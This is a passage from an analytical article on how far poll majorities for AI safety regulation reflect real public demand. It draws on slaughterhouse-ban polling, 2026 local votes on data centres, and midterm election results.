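Animal advocates have already seen how a broad poll result can change when the question becomes more specific. In 2017, the Sentience Institute, which later ran the AI survey with the "I support" and "I oppose" statements, asked about 1,100 American adults whether they agreed with similar statements about farming. Forty-nine percent supported a ban on factory farming, and 47 percent supported a ban on slaughterhouses, which supply nearly all the meat Americans eat.

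Rethink Priorities repeated the poll with fuller wording and found support close to 15 percent. In November 2024, about 36 percent of Denver voters supported an ordinance to ban slaughterhouses, which would have closed the one in the city. In Sonoma County, California, about 15 percent voted for a ban on large animal farms. Berkeley passed a similar ban, but the city had no such farms to close.

Neither the first poll nor the re-test predicted these results exactly. Denver is more liberal than the country, which may be why the ordinance did better than 15 percent. But no one could have inferred from the 2017 figures that a slaughterhouse ban would lose nearly two to one there. Respondents were probably objecting to cruelty, just as people who agree that AI companies should "demonstrate they can control" their systems may be objecting to recklessness.

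The drop may be smaller for AI. Most Americans eat meat, so a ban on slaughterhouses conflicts with what they do every day, whereas a pause on more powerful AI would leave today's chatbots in place. People may also feel more pressure to disapprove of factory farming than to hold a particular view of AI. Rethink Priorities looked for such pressure in answers about pausing AI and found no sign of it in either direction.

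The AI results have also held up better in re-tests. When Rethink Priorities gave both sides' views of a six-month pause, supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one. The analogy is stronger for the most drastic policies. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, only 30 percent chose to stop the development of powerful AI. A ban on all uses of AI would disrupt many people's habits, since 46 percent of Echelon Insights' respondents said they used it often or sometimes.

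### Votes on data centres

Data centres are the one part of AI policy on which many Americans have voted. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require public approval for large tax-financing districts of the kind that data centres use (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026). In June, early results pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban on data centres in Monterey Park, California (Baustin, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, 2026).

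The largest test came on November 3, when the side that wanted limits on data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 restrictions, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 measures that would have helped data centres. Lundry counted 46 wins for restriction among 47 measures in 10 states. The one exception in both counts was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75 percent of 430 voters rejected a review requirement.

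Across Lundry's 47 measures and roughly 260,000 votes, 73 percent went to the restrictive side. Earlier polls on local data centres had found similar majorities. Among people who took a side, 71 percent were opposed in YouGov's late-spring poll, 81 percent in Annenberg's summer survey and 70 percent in Echelon Insights' June poll. A University of Massachusetts survey in August found 65 percent opposed, its researchers reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Unlike the slaughterhouse polls, these polls had measured something people would act on.

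The opposition had also persisted after respondents saw some counterarguments. Echelon Insights asked them about six common complaints, such as strain on the power grid, then showed them six arguments in favour of data centres, including jobs and tax revenue. Opposition to a local data centre "to power artificial intelligence" fell only from 62 to 58 percent. The purpose of the building made a bigger difference, as opposition to a data centre for online searches and video streaming was 53 percent before the arguments and 48 percent afterwards.

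But the places that voted weren't a random sample of the country. Residents usually get such a measure onto the ballot because somebody wants to build nearby, and Ohio alone had 21 of the 47. Opinion also depends on how close the building would be. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centres nationally, while 52 percent opposed them in the state and 65 percent in their own town. A town's vote against a data centre is therefore a mandate to keep it out of that town, but it isn't evidence that a national majority wants to halt construction, let alone slow AI.

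The type of measure seemed to make a difference too, as Lundry's averages suggest.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87 |
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centres | 10 | 81 |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79 |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78 |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74 |
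| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71 |
| Process rules that don't mention data centres | 5 | 51 |

Lundry concludes that people vote against a data centre they can picture but divide over procedures. That is plausible, but each town voted on a different measure, so the differences in results may reflect the towns as much as the wording. Harwood also pulls down the average for the last group, which is 57 percent without it. If Lundry is right, poll majorities for the audits, independent reviews and licensing that AI safety campaigners want may be softer than majorities against a building, because those are procedures too.

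Voters' reasons also had little to do with the risks that AI safety polls describe. In TrueDot's survey, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, while 15 percent named harms from AI. In the Massachusetts survey, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment when they explained their views in their own words.

### Victories for candidates

Candidates who campaigned against data centres also won. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on platforms that included hard-line positions against data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their money into wins. The Massachusetts researchers suggest that the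 backlash helped Democrats take Congress.

Dahl's objection applies to all of this. Most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but opponents made up 76 percent of the electorate, so this group included much of the country. Sixty-two percent of Republicans were also opposed and still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so their opposition, though real, didn't decide their vote.

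Other evidence weakens the case that Democrats have a mandate on AI. According to Reason, Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't, though this could be because Republicans had also turned against data centres. In September, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI, according to a New York Times/Siena poll described in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A governor who promised to stop approving data centres can reasonably claim a mandate to do that. A new Congress that passes a law on testing AI models can claim that the public approves, but it can hardly claim that the public elected it to pass that law.

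### The case for taking the majorities at face value

Supporters of regulation could object that this standard is too strict. If legislators could act only on the issues voters rank first, they would pass few laws except on prices. Candidates for Congress rarely campaign on aircraft maintenance, but the public still expects the government to make airlines inspect their planes.

Some of the majorities are also too large for wording to explain. The Quinnipiac University Poll found 86 percent support for independent safety standards, even with a trade-off in the question. The wording would have to add 36 points for true support to be only half. The largest randomised effect on support for AI policy in the previous sections was 12 points. TrueDot's experiment found a 24-point effect, though on importance and not support, and subtracting even that would leave 62 percent. Pollsters have also found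 majorities for oversight using forced choices, trade-off clauses, a question written jointly with an opponent and a survey that gave both sides' arguments. This is stronger evidence than repeated results from one biased question, which would prove little. Independent pollsters also agree closely on how many people think AI is moving too fast.

This argument holds for the general idea that the government should require some safety checks on AI. It doesn't extend to a particular law, because the consistent majorities are for different policies. Independent standards, a federal agency, tests for hiring software and a pause until AI is safe each have majority support, but a person can support one and reject another. The figures also vary more when questions describe the policy and its alternatives more precisely.

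In *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), the political scientist V. O. Key described a "permissive consensus", in which the public would accept government action without demanding it. Support for AI safety rules in 2026 fits that description well. Legislators who vote for testing requirements are unlikely to lose their seats over it and, unless a data centre is involved, those who vote against them probably won't either.

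A statewide referendum on a written AI law would be a better test than another poll. Voters would see the law's text, hear months of paid argument from both sides and know that the result would count. None of the 41 measures Ballotpedia listed regulated AI models or the companies that develop them. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to decide three more local measures in December, all about data centres.
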